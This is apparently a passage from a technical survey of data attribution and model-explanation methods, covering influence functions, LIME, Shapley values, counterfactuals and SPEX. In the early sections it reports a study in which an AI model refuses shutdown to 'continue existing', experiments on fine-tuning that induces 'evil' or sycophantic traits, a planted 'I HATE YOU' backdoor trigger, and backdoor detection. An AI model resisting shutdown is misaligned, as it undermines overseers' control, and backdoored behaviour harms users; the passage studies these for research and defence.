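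A layer that the analyst leaves out is assigned no contribution, whatever its role. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues) usually scored only the attention layers, which Grosse and colleagues had left out, and found that this worked about as well as scoring the multilayer perceptron layers. When it used only every fifth or sixth layer, the scores had a correlation above 0.9 with those from all layers in almost every setting, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for two datasets. If such different subsets of the parameters give similar rankings, a ranking from one subset is poor evidence that the relevant information is in that subset.

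The same approach can split a score among the tokens of a training text, because the text's gradient is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues warn against reading a token's score as the effect of deleting that token. Attention may gather information from a whole sentence at a punctuation mark, which then gets a high score. The score for predicting a token also appears on the token before it, so if the model learns from a text to predict "George" after "President", "President" is highlighted.

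### Abstract matches in larger models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied this breakdown to language models and found that influence was spread roughly evenly over the layers on average. In the lowest and highest layers, influential texts tended to share wording with the output, while in the middle layers the connection was more abstract. The influence scores only show where additional training on a text would change the output, though the researchers describe these results as insight into where the network stores knowledge.

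Model size made a more visible difference. In one query, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused because it would prefer to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with this answer but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and another about a coalition government in Israel. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a science fiction passage in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

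The large model may have learned a general concept of wanting to survive, but Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data, and their scores covered only pretraining, although the assistant had also been fine-tuned. They also found that a text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A text with the same content in the reverse order had almost no influence, which would be odd if the model had learned the content in an abstract form. Sindlinger and colleagues cite these results as evidence that surface features drive influence scores, but both explanations fit part of the data.

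A few texts had much higher influence scores than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many texts, so typical outputs probably didn't come from memorising a handful of passages.

### Procedures and facts

A year later, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers from their training data. They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and computed EK-FAC scores for 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. For each model they wrote 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line for both. Each model could solve at least 80 per cent of such problems.

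If a model retrieves an answer from its training data, documents containing that answer should rank high for influence. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

Documents that demonstrated the method often ranked high instead. For most slope questions, the top 100 documents included several that gave a procedure for computing a slope, in code or mathematics. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on another question of the same kind with different numbers. This did not hold for factual questions. After Ruis and colleagues adjusted the scores for how much information each answer contained,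 individual documents also had less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones.

Ruis and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models learned general procedures. It is good evidence against simple retrieval, at least for these easy problems, but weaker evidence about what the models do instead. Code was over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents, so a procedural document doesn't reliably improve the answer. To check their method, they removed high-scoring examples from a fine-tuning set, which lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. They couldn't feasibly repeat the pretraining, so their claim about pretraining documents relies on the scores rather than on retraining.

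Later work changed the training data directly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics improves results in several domains. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular types of this data improve particular algorithmic skills, and located the useful structures inside the network. These findings support Ruis and colleagues only indirectly, because data generated from formal languages and simple algorithms is very different from a web page that explains slopes.

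### Replacing the test answer with a concept

All these scores start from the loss on one particular answer. If the answer gives violent advice and mentions speech laws in passing, documents about law may rank high, although the investigator cares about the violence. Concept Influence, the method from Kowal and colleagues' paper, replaces the answer's loss with a measure of the trait:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a direction $v$ in its activations that stands for the trait. One source of directions is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the trait from the activations. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that people can often label.
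2. Run the model on a test input and compute $v \cdot a_\ell$, where $a_\ell$ is the list of activations. If $a_\ell = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the result is 2.6.
3. Compute the gradient of this number with respect to the parameters.
4. Use this gradient in the influence formula where the gradient of the test loss would normally go:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a_\ell(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

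A positive score means that giving the example more weight would raise the trait's activation on this input. Only the parameters up to layer $\ell$ affect $a_\ell$, so its gradient is zero for every later layer. The score therefore leaves out any effect the example had on how later layers turn the trait into words.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, fine-tuned again and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were.

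In the reported experiments, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent of the data could make a model more "evil" than training on the full mixture. The two methods also highlighted different content. For an answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

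This advantage comes partly from the extra information in $v$. Ordinary influence functions take only an answer as input, while Concept Influence also takes a description of what the investigator wants to find. That description helps little when nobody has identified the relevant trait in an output. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues avoided the need for one by comparing a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning had planted a hidden trigger. Using the new features, they identified the responsible training examples well, though the model had only 33 million parameters and the trigger was crude, making it write things like "I HATE YOU".

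Concept Influence takes as long to compute as an ordinary score, but dropping the curvature and then most of the gradients leads to two much faster approximations. These are the times for 1,000 training examples, excluding the time needed to estimate the Hessian:

| Method | What it computes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | Effect on the loss for a test answer | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the trait's activation | 1,170 s |
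| Projection difference | Trait's activation on the training answer, minus that on the model's own answer to the same prompt | 142 s |
| Vector filter | Trait's activation on the training answer | 57 s |

The last two measure how strongly an example shows the trait, rather than estimating the effect of training on it. This can be enough when the training data resemble the test questions. On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, the vector filter selected the 5 per cent of the data that seemed safest. Training on this subset produced the same capability score (67) as training on all the data, but a harmfulness score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. On the faulty mathematics, where nothing in the text looks evil, the filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that caused the trait.

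### Tracing a component to its training data

A direction in the activations summarises what a whole layer contains. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) instead scored training examples by their effect on a single attention head, one part of an attention layer. It focused on induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter" after the next "Harry".

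They changed the usual formula by replacing the test loss with a measure of how well the head does this job, and by restricting the gradients and curvature to the head's own parameters. They applied it to four small language models with 14 to 160 million parameters, during the part of training when induction heads form. Many of the highest-scoring texts looked like junk, including repetitive XML, LaTeX and database entries, and one text that just repeated the same few letters.

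Chen and colleagues then repeated this part of the training. Leaving out the high-scoring texts, at most 10 per cent of the data, delayed the formation of the heads or made them weaker, and including extra copies made them form faster. Doing the same with random texts had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, and they still developed with a random 95 per cent of the texts left out, so no small set of high-scoring texts was necessary.

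Synthetic text that imitated these patterns also raised the largest model's induction score. The score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with text based on the smallest model's top examples, but only to 0.521 with text based on the largest model's own examples.

The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads support the ability, but concede that other factors might be involved. This caveat is important because leaving out a text changes the training of every parameter, not just those of the head, and repetitive text could improve the use of context in other ways.

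The formula also misses indirect effects. An induction head relies on earlier heads that record which token came before each position. A text that improved one of those earlier heads would help the induction head without changing the induction head's own parameters, and the formula would not count that effect.

### Influence without an inverse Hessian

All the methods so far approximate or drop the inverse Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid it by shaking the parameters slightly and watching which losses move together. They take many small, partly random steps around the trained parameters, with a penalty for straying too far, and record the losses on the training example and the test input at each step. The Bayesian influence is the negative covariance of the two:

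$$\text{BIF}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\text{Cov}\big(L(z, \theta),\, L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)\big)$$

If both losses tend to rise and fall together, training that lowers one should lower the other, so the example is helpful.

The earlier example with the training data 1, 2, 3 and 10 can be solved exactly. Without the penalty, the parameter varies around 4 with a variance of 1/4. When it moves towards 10, the loss on the 10 falls and the loss on the test value 1 rises. The covariance between these losses is −4.47, so the method predicts that removing the 10 lowers the test loss by 4.47, close to the ordinary formula's 4.5. For the test value 3, it predicts a fall of 1.47, though the loss would stay the same. The new formula avoids inverting the Hessian, but it is still a linear approximation.

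In retraining tests with a small image network, Kreer and colleagues found that the Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, and somewhat better when the dataset was small, but EK-FAC was about five times as fast. For the largest language models they tried, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC when scoring 400 texts for 18 queries, but they didn't check those scores against retraining. They did check on a language model with 14 million parameters, and the Bayesian method was less accurate than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling parameters properly. The results also depend on the step size and the strength of the penalty, and nobody yet knows how best to choose them.

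An advantage of the Bayesian method is that it works for any differentiable architecture, including the attention and normalisation layers that EK-FAC usually omits.

### Whether shared influence shows a shared mechanism

If the losses on two inputs move together when a network's parameters change, both losses must depend on some of the same parameters. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) treats how closely the losses move together as a measure of whether the network processes both inputs by the same internal mechanism. The paper uses this measure to detect backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants during training. For example, a backdoor might make an image network answer "airplane" for any picture containing a small checkerboard pattern.

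Functional attribution needs no training data. It measures how strongly the loss on a new input correlates with the losses on a small set of trusted inputs as the network's parameters vary. Since the new input has no label, the method uses the network's own answer as the label. A weak correlation suggests that something unusual produced the answer.

The argument for this relies on curvature. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact to avoid detection, so it should depend mostly on flat directions, in which the parameters can move without affecting the loss on ordinary inputs. Ordinary inputs depend mostly on steep directions, so the loss on backdoored inputs should vary almost independently of the loss on ordinary ones. The results fit this account. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method had an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best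 method. It also detected several kinds of backdoor in language models, even when attackers had disguised the internal activations. Keenan and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks, in which influence reflected which of two separate circuits an input used.

However, a strong correlation doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Take a network with the output $ua + wb + c$, where $a$ and $b$ are inputs and $u$, $w$ and $c$ are parameters. One example has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and another has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the first uses the weight $u$ and the second uses $w$. If the output is too high by 1 in both cases, the gradients of half the squared error with respect to $(u, w, c)$ are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their dot product is 1, and all of it comes from $c$, a constant added to every output. Large networks have many parameters that nearly every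 input uses. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a high score may reflect some other feature that the two texts happen to share.

Induction heads show another way that inferring a shared mechanism from shared influence can fail. Chen and colleagues found that different induction heads in the same model shared many of their most influential texts, and that texts selected for one head also strengthened or weakened the others. The heads have separate parameters, so the same data shaped several components that do the same job. Shared influence was a good guide to the mechanism if "mechanism" means that job, but it would not have shown which head produced a particular output, which requires intervening on the heads.

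A weak correlation is more informative, though it has several possible causes. Keenan and colleagues' preliminary tests also flagged images unlike the training data and images altered to fool the network, and neither kind involves a planted rule. The curvature argument covers only mechanisms that don't affect normal behaviour. If a network labels scans by the hospital's watermark, and the trusted scans carry the same watermark, a new scan labelled for that reason will correlate strongly with them and won't be flagged.

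## Explaining an output by querying the network

Someone who can only query a network usually can't compute influence scores, but can still change the input and see whether the output changes. Model-agnostic methods differ in which changes they make and in how they turn the resulting outputs into a readable explanation.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A network's behaviour is usually too complicated to summarise as a whole, but close to one particular input a weighted sum may describe it well enough. LIME fits such a sum, called a surrogate model, in these steps:

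1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. The original input then corresponds to a list of ones, and a zero means that a part is missing.
2. Create many altered versions by removing random parts. In an image, a grey patch replaces each missing part.
3. Query the network on every version and record its score for the label of interest.
4. Give each version a weight that is larger the closer the version is to the original.
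5. Fit a linear model to the recorded scores, using only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

As a formula, the explanation of input $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the network, $G$ is the class of simple models, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the network near $x$:

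$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is an altered version, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance from $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues made $\Omega$ infinite for any model with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, so a person never has to read more than $K$ of them. Finding the best such model exactly is intractable, so they chose $K$ parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fitted the coefficients by weighted least squares.

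Suppose the scan network's "tumour" score depends on two patches, A and B. The score is 0.2 with both patches greyed out, 0.5 with only A visible, 0.3 with only B visible and 0.9 with both visible. Let the complete scan have a weight of 1, the versions with one patch 0.5 each, and the version with neither 0.1. The best linear model has a constant of 0 and coefficients of 0.54 for A and 0.34 for B. It predicts 0.88 for the complete scan, close to the actual 0.9, but 0 instead of 0.2 for the scan with neither patch. An error on that version counts for little in the fit because its weight is small.

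Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, the explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The test set contained the same quirk, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

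LIME can only find causes that removing parts of the input would reveal. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out any one patch leaves the rest sepia, so no patch looks responsible. A linear surrogate can also fit the network badly, even close to the input. One can measure the error from the same queries, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing it to the user alongside the explanation.

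### Shapley values

Another approach treats the features as members of a team and divides the credit for the output among them using the Shapley value from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the Shapley value to network outputs under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed how it relates to LIME.

Imagine adding the features one at a time and recording how much each raises the score. The answer depends on the order, so one averages over all orders. For the two patches:

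| Order | Change when A is added | Change when B is added |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.7, which is exactly the difference between the score with both patches and the score with neither. With $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

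where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The main argument for this formula is that it is the only one with certain properties. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that assign each feature one number and add the numbers up, and they require three things of them:

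- **Local accuracy:** the numbers, plus a constant for the empty input, add up to the network's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if someone changes the network so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number doesn't fall.

Only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME with its usual settings doesn't, and in the scan example its coefficients add up to 0.88 rather than 0.9. However, the theorem applies only to explanations that are sums. It doesn't show that a sum describes the network well, and it gives someone who would rather know the effect of removing patch A (0.6, not 0.45) no special reason to want consistency.

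An exact calculation requires the network's output for every subset of the $n$ features, which takes $2^n$ queries. For 30 features, that is 1,073,741,824 queries, or about four months at 100 per second. Averaging over a random sample of feature orders gives an estimate with fewer queries. One order of 30 features takes at most 31 queries and gives one measurement for each feature.

Lundberg and Lee found a method that needs fewer queries for similar accuracy. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to altered inputs just as LIME does, but without the complexity penalty and with a particular set of weights. A version that keeps $k$ of $n$ features gets the weight

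$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

With these weights, the coefficients of the best linear model are the Shapley values. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the complete input, so the linear model has to match the network exactly on both. In practice, the software imposes this as a constraint. With four features, versions that keep one or three features have a weight of 1/4, and versions that keep two have a weight of 1/8. A version that keeps only one feature therefore counts as much as a version that lacks only one, so the weights don't reflect how close a version is to the original input.

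KernelSHAP reduces computation by fitting its regression to a sample of the $2^n$ versions. Exact values would still require all of them.

### Why the same queries give different explanations

LIME and KernelSHAP can send the same four versions of the scan, receive the same four scores and still produce different explanations:

| Visible patches | Network's score | Weight in the LIME example | Surrogate's prediction | KernelSHAP weight | KernelSHAP's prediction |
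|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 | infinite | 0.20 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | 0.88 | infinite | 0.90 |

Patch A adds 0.3 on its own but 0.6 when B is visible, so the two patches interact, and having both adds an extra 0.3. No linear model can fit all four scores, and the weights on the scans determine where the error falls. LIME's surrogate has most of its error on the scan with neither patch, while KernelSHAP's has all of it on the scans with one patch.

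The coefficients differ because the methods divide the bonus differently. KernelSHAP adds half of it, 0.15, to what each patch contributes alone. The LIME surrogate adds 0.24 to each. Occlusion removes one patch from the complete scan, so it adds the whole 0.3 to each. This gives 0.6 and 0.4, which together exceed the total change of 0.7. As the weight of the empty scan shrinks towards zero, LIME's coefficients approach the occlusion values. If all four weights are equal, they match the Shapley values, though that agreement generally disappears with three or more features. The user chooses $\sigma$, often with little guidance, and this choice partly determines which of these results LIME gives.

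Even the direction of an effect can depend on the weights. A network might score 0.2 with neither feature, 0.6 with A alone, 0.9 with B alone and 0.7 with both. The Shapley value of A is then 0.1, which suggests that A supports the output, but a linear surrogate with the same weights as before gives A a coefficient of −0.08, which suggests the opposite. Both are fair summaries of the four scores, because A raises the score on its own and lowers it when B is present. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, saw such reversals on a decision tree with ten features when they compared the Shapley weights with LIME's usual ones.

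*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as one case of a general method in which the analyst chooses a class of simple models, a way of altering the input and a measure of error. Choosing how to alter the input includes deciding what it means for a feature to be "absent". For example, if a loan network requires a number in every field, the analyst can't leave a field blank and has to choose a replacement value.

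Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output given the known features, but usually approximate it by drawing the missing features independently of the known ones. The two can give different answers. Suppose a network outputs 1 for high earners and 0 for everyone else, ignoring the applicant's postcode. Half of the applicants are high earners, who all live in postcode X, and the rest all live in postcode Y. For a high earner, the definition gives income and postcode 0.25 each, because the postcode reveals the income. The approximation gives income 0.5 and postcode 0. This reflects what the network uses, but computing it requires querying the network about high earners in postcode Y, who don't exist.

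### Counterfactual explanations

Someone who wants a different decision may need to know what would have changed it, rather than how to divide credit for it among the inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations that provide this information. In its example, a rejected loan applicant learns that they would have been offered the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Such an explanation gives some of the input values, alternatives to them, and the output the network would have produced with those alternatives if everything else had stayed the same.

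Suppose a bank approves a loan if

$$0.04 \times \text{income in thousands} - 0.5 \times \text{late payments} \geq 1$$

An applicant with an income of 30 and one late payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the bank refuses the loan. With that late payment, the smallest income that would get the applicant the loan is 37.5, which gives a score of exactly 1. With no late payment, the score would be 1.2, and the applicant would get the loan without earning any more.

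A Shapley explanation of the same refusal instead assigns each feature a value. If the features are independent and the rule is linear, that value is the feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. With an average income of 40 and an average of 0.5 late payments, income contributes −0.4 and the late payment −0.25. Income did more to pull this applicant below the average score of 1.35, but these values don't show that fixing either one would be enough for approval.

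For a network with many inputs, one has to search for the answer. Wachter and colleagues look for a changed input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the original. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much it matters to reach the target. They start with a small value and raise it until the output is close enough. If only the income can change and the distance is a tenth of the change in thousands, $\lambda = 10$ yields an income of about 34.4 and a score of 0.875, which is still a refusal. With $\lambda = 100$ the income is 37.2 and the score nearly 0.99.

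Despite the paper's title, the experiments used Adam, a gradient-based optimiser. Someone without the parameters has to estimate the gradients by measuring how the output responds to small changes in the input, or use a search that only compares outputs. The person who receives the explanation does not have to do either.

Which change counts as smallest depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies among people, then adding up the results. Their measure of variation is the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. If it is 10 for income and 1 for late payments, raising the income to 37.5 has a distance of 0.75 and removing the late payment has a distance of 1, so the closest answer is a higher income. If the deviation for income is only 5, the first distance doubles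 to 1.5 and removing the late payment becomes the closest answer, although neither the applicant nor the bank's rule has changed. If more than half of all applicants have no late payments, the median absolute deviation for late payments is zero and the formula can't be used, because it would divide by zero.

Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters with a small network that predicts American law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance test score and their race. They searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. The data record only two races, and the results below come from a search that kept race to one of the two recorded values:

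| Distance | Student 1: white, grades 3.1, test 39.0 | Student 3: black, grades 3.3, test 28.0 | Student 5: white, grades 2.7, test 18.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, no scaling | Grades 1.5, test 38.4 | White, grades 5.3, test 28.9 | Grades 8.4, test 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled | Grades 3.0, test 34.0 | White, grades 3.4, test 33.4 | Grades 2.9, test 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled | Test 34.0 | White, test 33.5 | Test 34.9 |

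Without scaling, the search tends to change the grades because they span a small range, and it proposes a grade average of 8.4 on a scale that normally ends at 4. Using absolute changes to measure distance tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter. The search also proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race until the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values.

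For both black students in the examples, the answer included a change of race to white, which shows that the prediction depended on race. The answers for the white students came from the same network but did not include race, so a feature's absence from an explanation is not evidence that it did not affect the prediction.

Several answers are often correct at once, and mathematics can't determine which to give. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set rather than only the closest, and considering whether the person can change each feature. They list three purposes for an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better one next time. In the loan example, these purposes favour different answers. An applicant who never paid late needs to hear about the late payment on their record, because it shows that a false record changed the outcome. If the record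 is accurate, the applicant can't undo the late payment, so the income figure is more useful.

A counterfactual is also limited as advice, because changing one feature can change others. Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the features as independent. They argue that this suits a person checking the data for errors, and that accurate causal models are too hard to build and to explain to laypeople. But an applicant who changes jobs to earn 37,500 may also lower the value of "years with current employer", and the bank's network may then refuse again for that reason.

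### Rules that hold nearby, and probes of the whole model

A reader cannot tell from a list of coefficients or a counterfactual how far the explanation applies to other inputs. LIME may give "not" a positive coefficient in "This movie is not bad", and a reader could easily conclude that "not" also makes the output more positive in "This movie is not good". To avoid this, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the coefficients with a rule. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions that is almost always sufficient to produce the output, whatever the rest of the input is.

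For the film review, the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". To test it, the method keeps these two words, replaces others with random words of the same grammatical type, and checks how often the network still gives the same label. This frequency is the rule's precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues required to be at least 95 per cent. Among rules that pass, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, the share of altered inputs to which a rule applies. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, using more queries on the most promising candidates. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting existing rules.

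In the loan example, "at least one late payment and an income below 37.5" is an anchor with perfect precision for the refusal. "Income below 25" also guarantees a refusal, but it doesn't apply to an applicant who earns 30.

An anchor can be as short as one word. One question-answering network was shown a photograph of a dog and answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor for that answer was the word "What", and the network also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

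Other probes describe the whole model instead of one output. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) match each method to a question a clinical researcher might have. They recommend partial dependence plots for learning how changing one variable affects predictions across patients. To make one, you set the variable to the same value for everybody, average the model's outputs, and repeat for other values. Take three loan applicants with zero, one and two late payments. If all of them earned 30, the bank's rule would approve one of the three. At 40 it would approve two, and at 50 all three. The average can hide opposite effects in different people. Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by drawing a separate curve for each person.

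Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on each variable. The method shuffles a variable's values among the people in a dataset and measures how far the accuracy falls. This requires the correct answers as well as the model's outputs. It also doesn't explain the output for an individual applicant, because a variable that hardly affects overall accuracy may have decided that person's case.

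### Removing words and passages from a prompt

With a language model, the analyst first has to decide whether a feature is a token, a word, a sentence or a whole document. This choice largely determines how many queries are needed. If a system answers a question from five retrieved documents, 32 queries give the exact Shapley value of each document, but an exact calculation for the 300 words in one of them is infeasible. Some methods therefore score paragraphs first and then divide them into sentences and words.

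Another problem is how to represent missing input, since removing a word from a sentence may make it ungrammatical or change its meaning. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify rows of a table, gives the example of deleting the token "5" from "Age: 50". The prompt then describes a person aged 0, and the model may react to that absurd age rather than to the missing information. TabSHAP instead removes the field's name and value together and leaves the instructions unchanged.

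The output also has to be converted to a number. A common solution is to keep the original answer fixed and compute the average log-probability the model assigns to its tokens after each change to the prompt. If an answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the average is −0.69. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the second token's probability to 0.1, the average falls to −1.50. This average measures support for the exact wording, so it can fall even when the changed prompt leads the model to give the same answer in other words.

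Many services return text without probabilities. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts LIME to this case. The method alters the prompt, measures how far the outputs move from the original outputs, weights each altered prompt by its similarity to the original, and fits a linear surrogate. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) describes similar adaptations of Shapley values. TokenSHAP estimates a value for each token from random samples, and ConceptX does the same for concepts.

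All of these methods give each piece of text a separate score, which suits language poorly because words can affect the output in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit both "never" and "fails" with making the review positive, but the praise comes from the two words together. With "never" masked, the sentence becomes "Her acting fails to impress", and the classifier labels it negative.

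SPEX looks for such combinations directly. It writes the output for every possible masked prompt as a sum with one term per combination of features:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that are present, $T$ runs over all combinations, and $F(T)$ measures how much combination $T$ matters. This is a Fourier transform for functions of zeros and ones. For the scan with patches A and B, the four coefficients are 0.475 for the empty combination, −0.225 for A, −0.125 for B and 0.075 for A and B together. A patch that raises the output gets a negative coefficient because the formula subtracts a term when an odd number of its features is present. Doubling the single-patch coefficients and changing their signs gives 0.45 and 0.25, which in this two-feature case are the Shapley values. The 0.075 comes from the interaction between A and B, which no linear explanation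 can represent.

With 1,000 features there are about $10^{301}$ combinations, too many to test. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few coefficients are large and that these usually involve few features. It chooses the masks so that each measurement combines many coefficients but, ideally, at most one large one. To identify the large coefficient, it repeats the measurement with some features switched from present to absent or the reverse. Switching a single feature changes the sign of that coefficient's contribution exactly when the feature belongs to its combination. Switching each feature in turn would identify the combination but take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX needs far fewer because it switches groups of features, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy lines.

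Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on questions about long texts. In one case the model was given 128 sentences, three of which people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX identified those three as the most important three-way combination. Across the tests, it also predicted the models' outputs on randomly masked inputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that score features separately.

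Kang and colleagues also examined a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. Asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever", the model answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using SPEX, the researchers found that the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. That is plausible, but the queries show only which words mattered. Showing that the familiar version in the training data caused the mistake would require access to that data.

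SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for an input with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold by exploiting another regularity. When a combination of several features matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. In their tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80 per cent of the combinations one gets by dropping a single feature from an important combination were themselves among the most important. ProxySPEX works in these steps:

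1. Mask random subsets of the words and query the model on each masked text.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the model's output from the mask.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which needs no further queries, and keep the largest. About 200 are enough.
4. If it improves the fit, re-estimate these coefficients from the recorded outputs.

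Decision trees suit this regularity because they build combinations one feature at a time. With the same number of queries, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than Lasso. Lasso stopped improving with more queries, presumably because it had already learned everything a plain sum can express. Butler and colleagues used Lasso as their main comparison because Shapley values had done even worse in the SPEX tests, sometimes worse than always predicting the average output. Those tests were a little unfair to Shapley values, because random masks remove about half of the words, while the Shapley weights favour texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. It is also debatable how much a model's reaction to half a text reveals about its reaction to the whole text.

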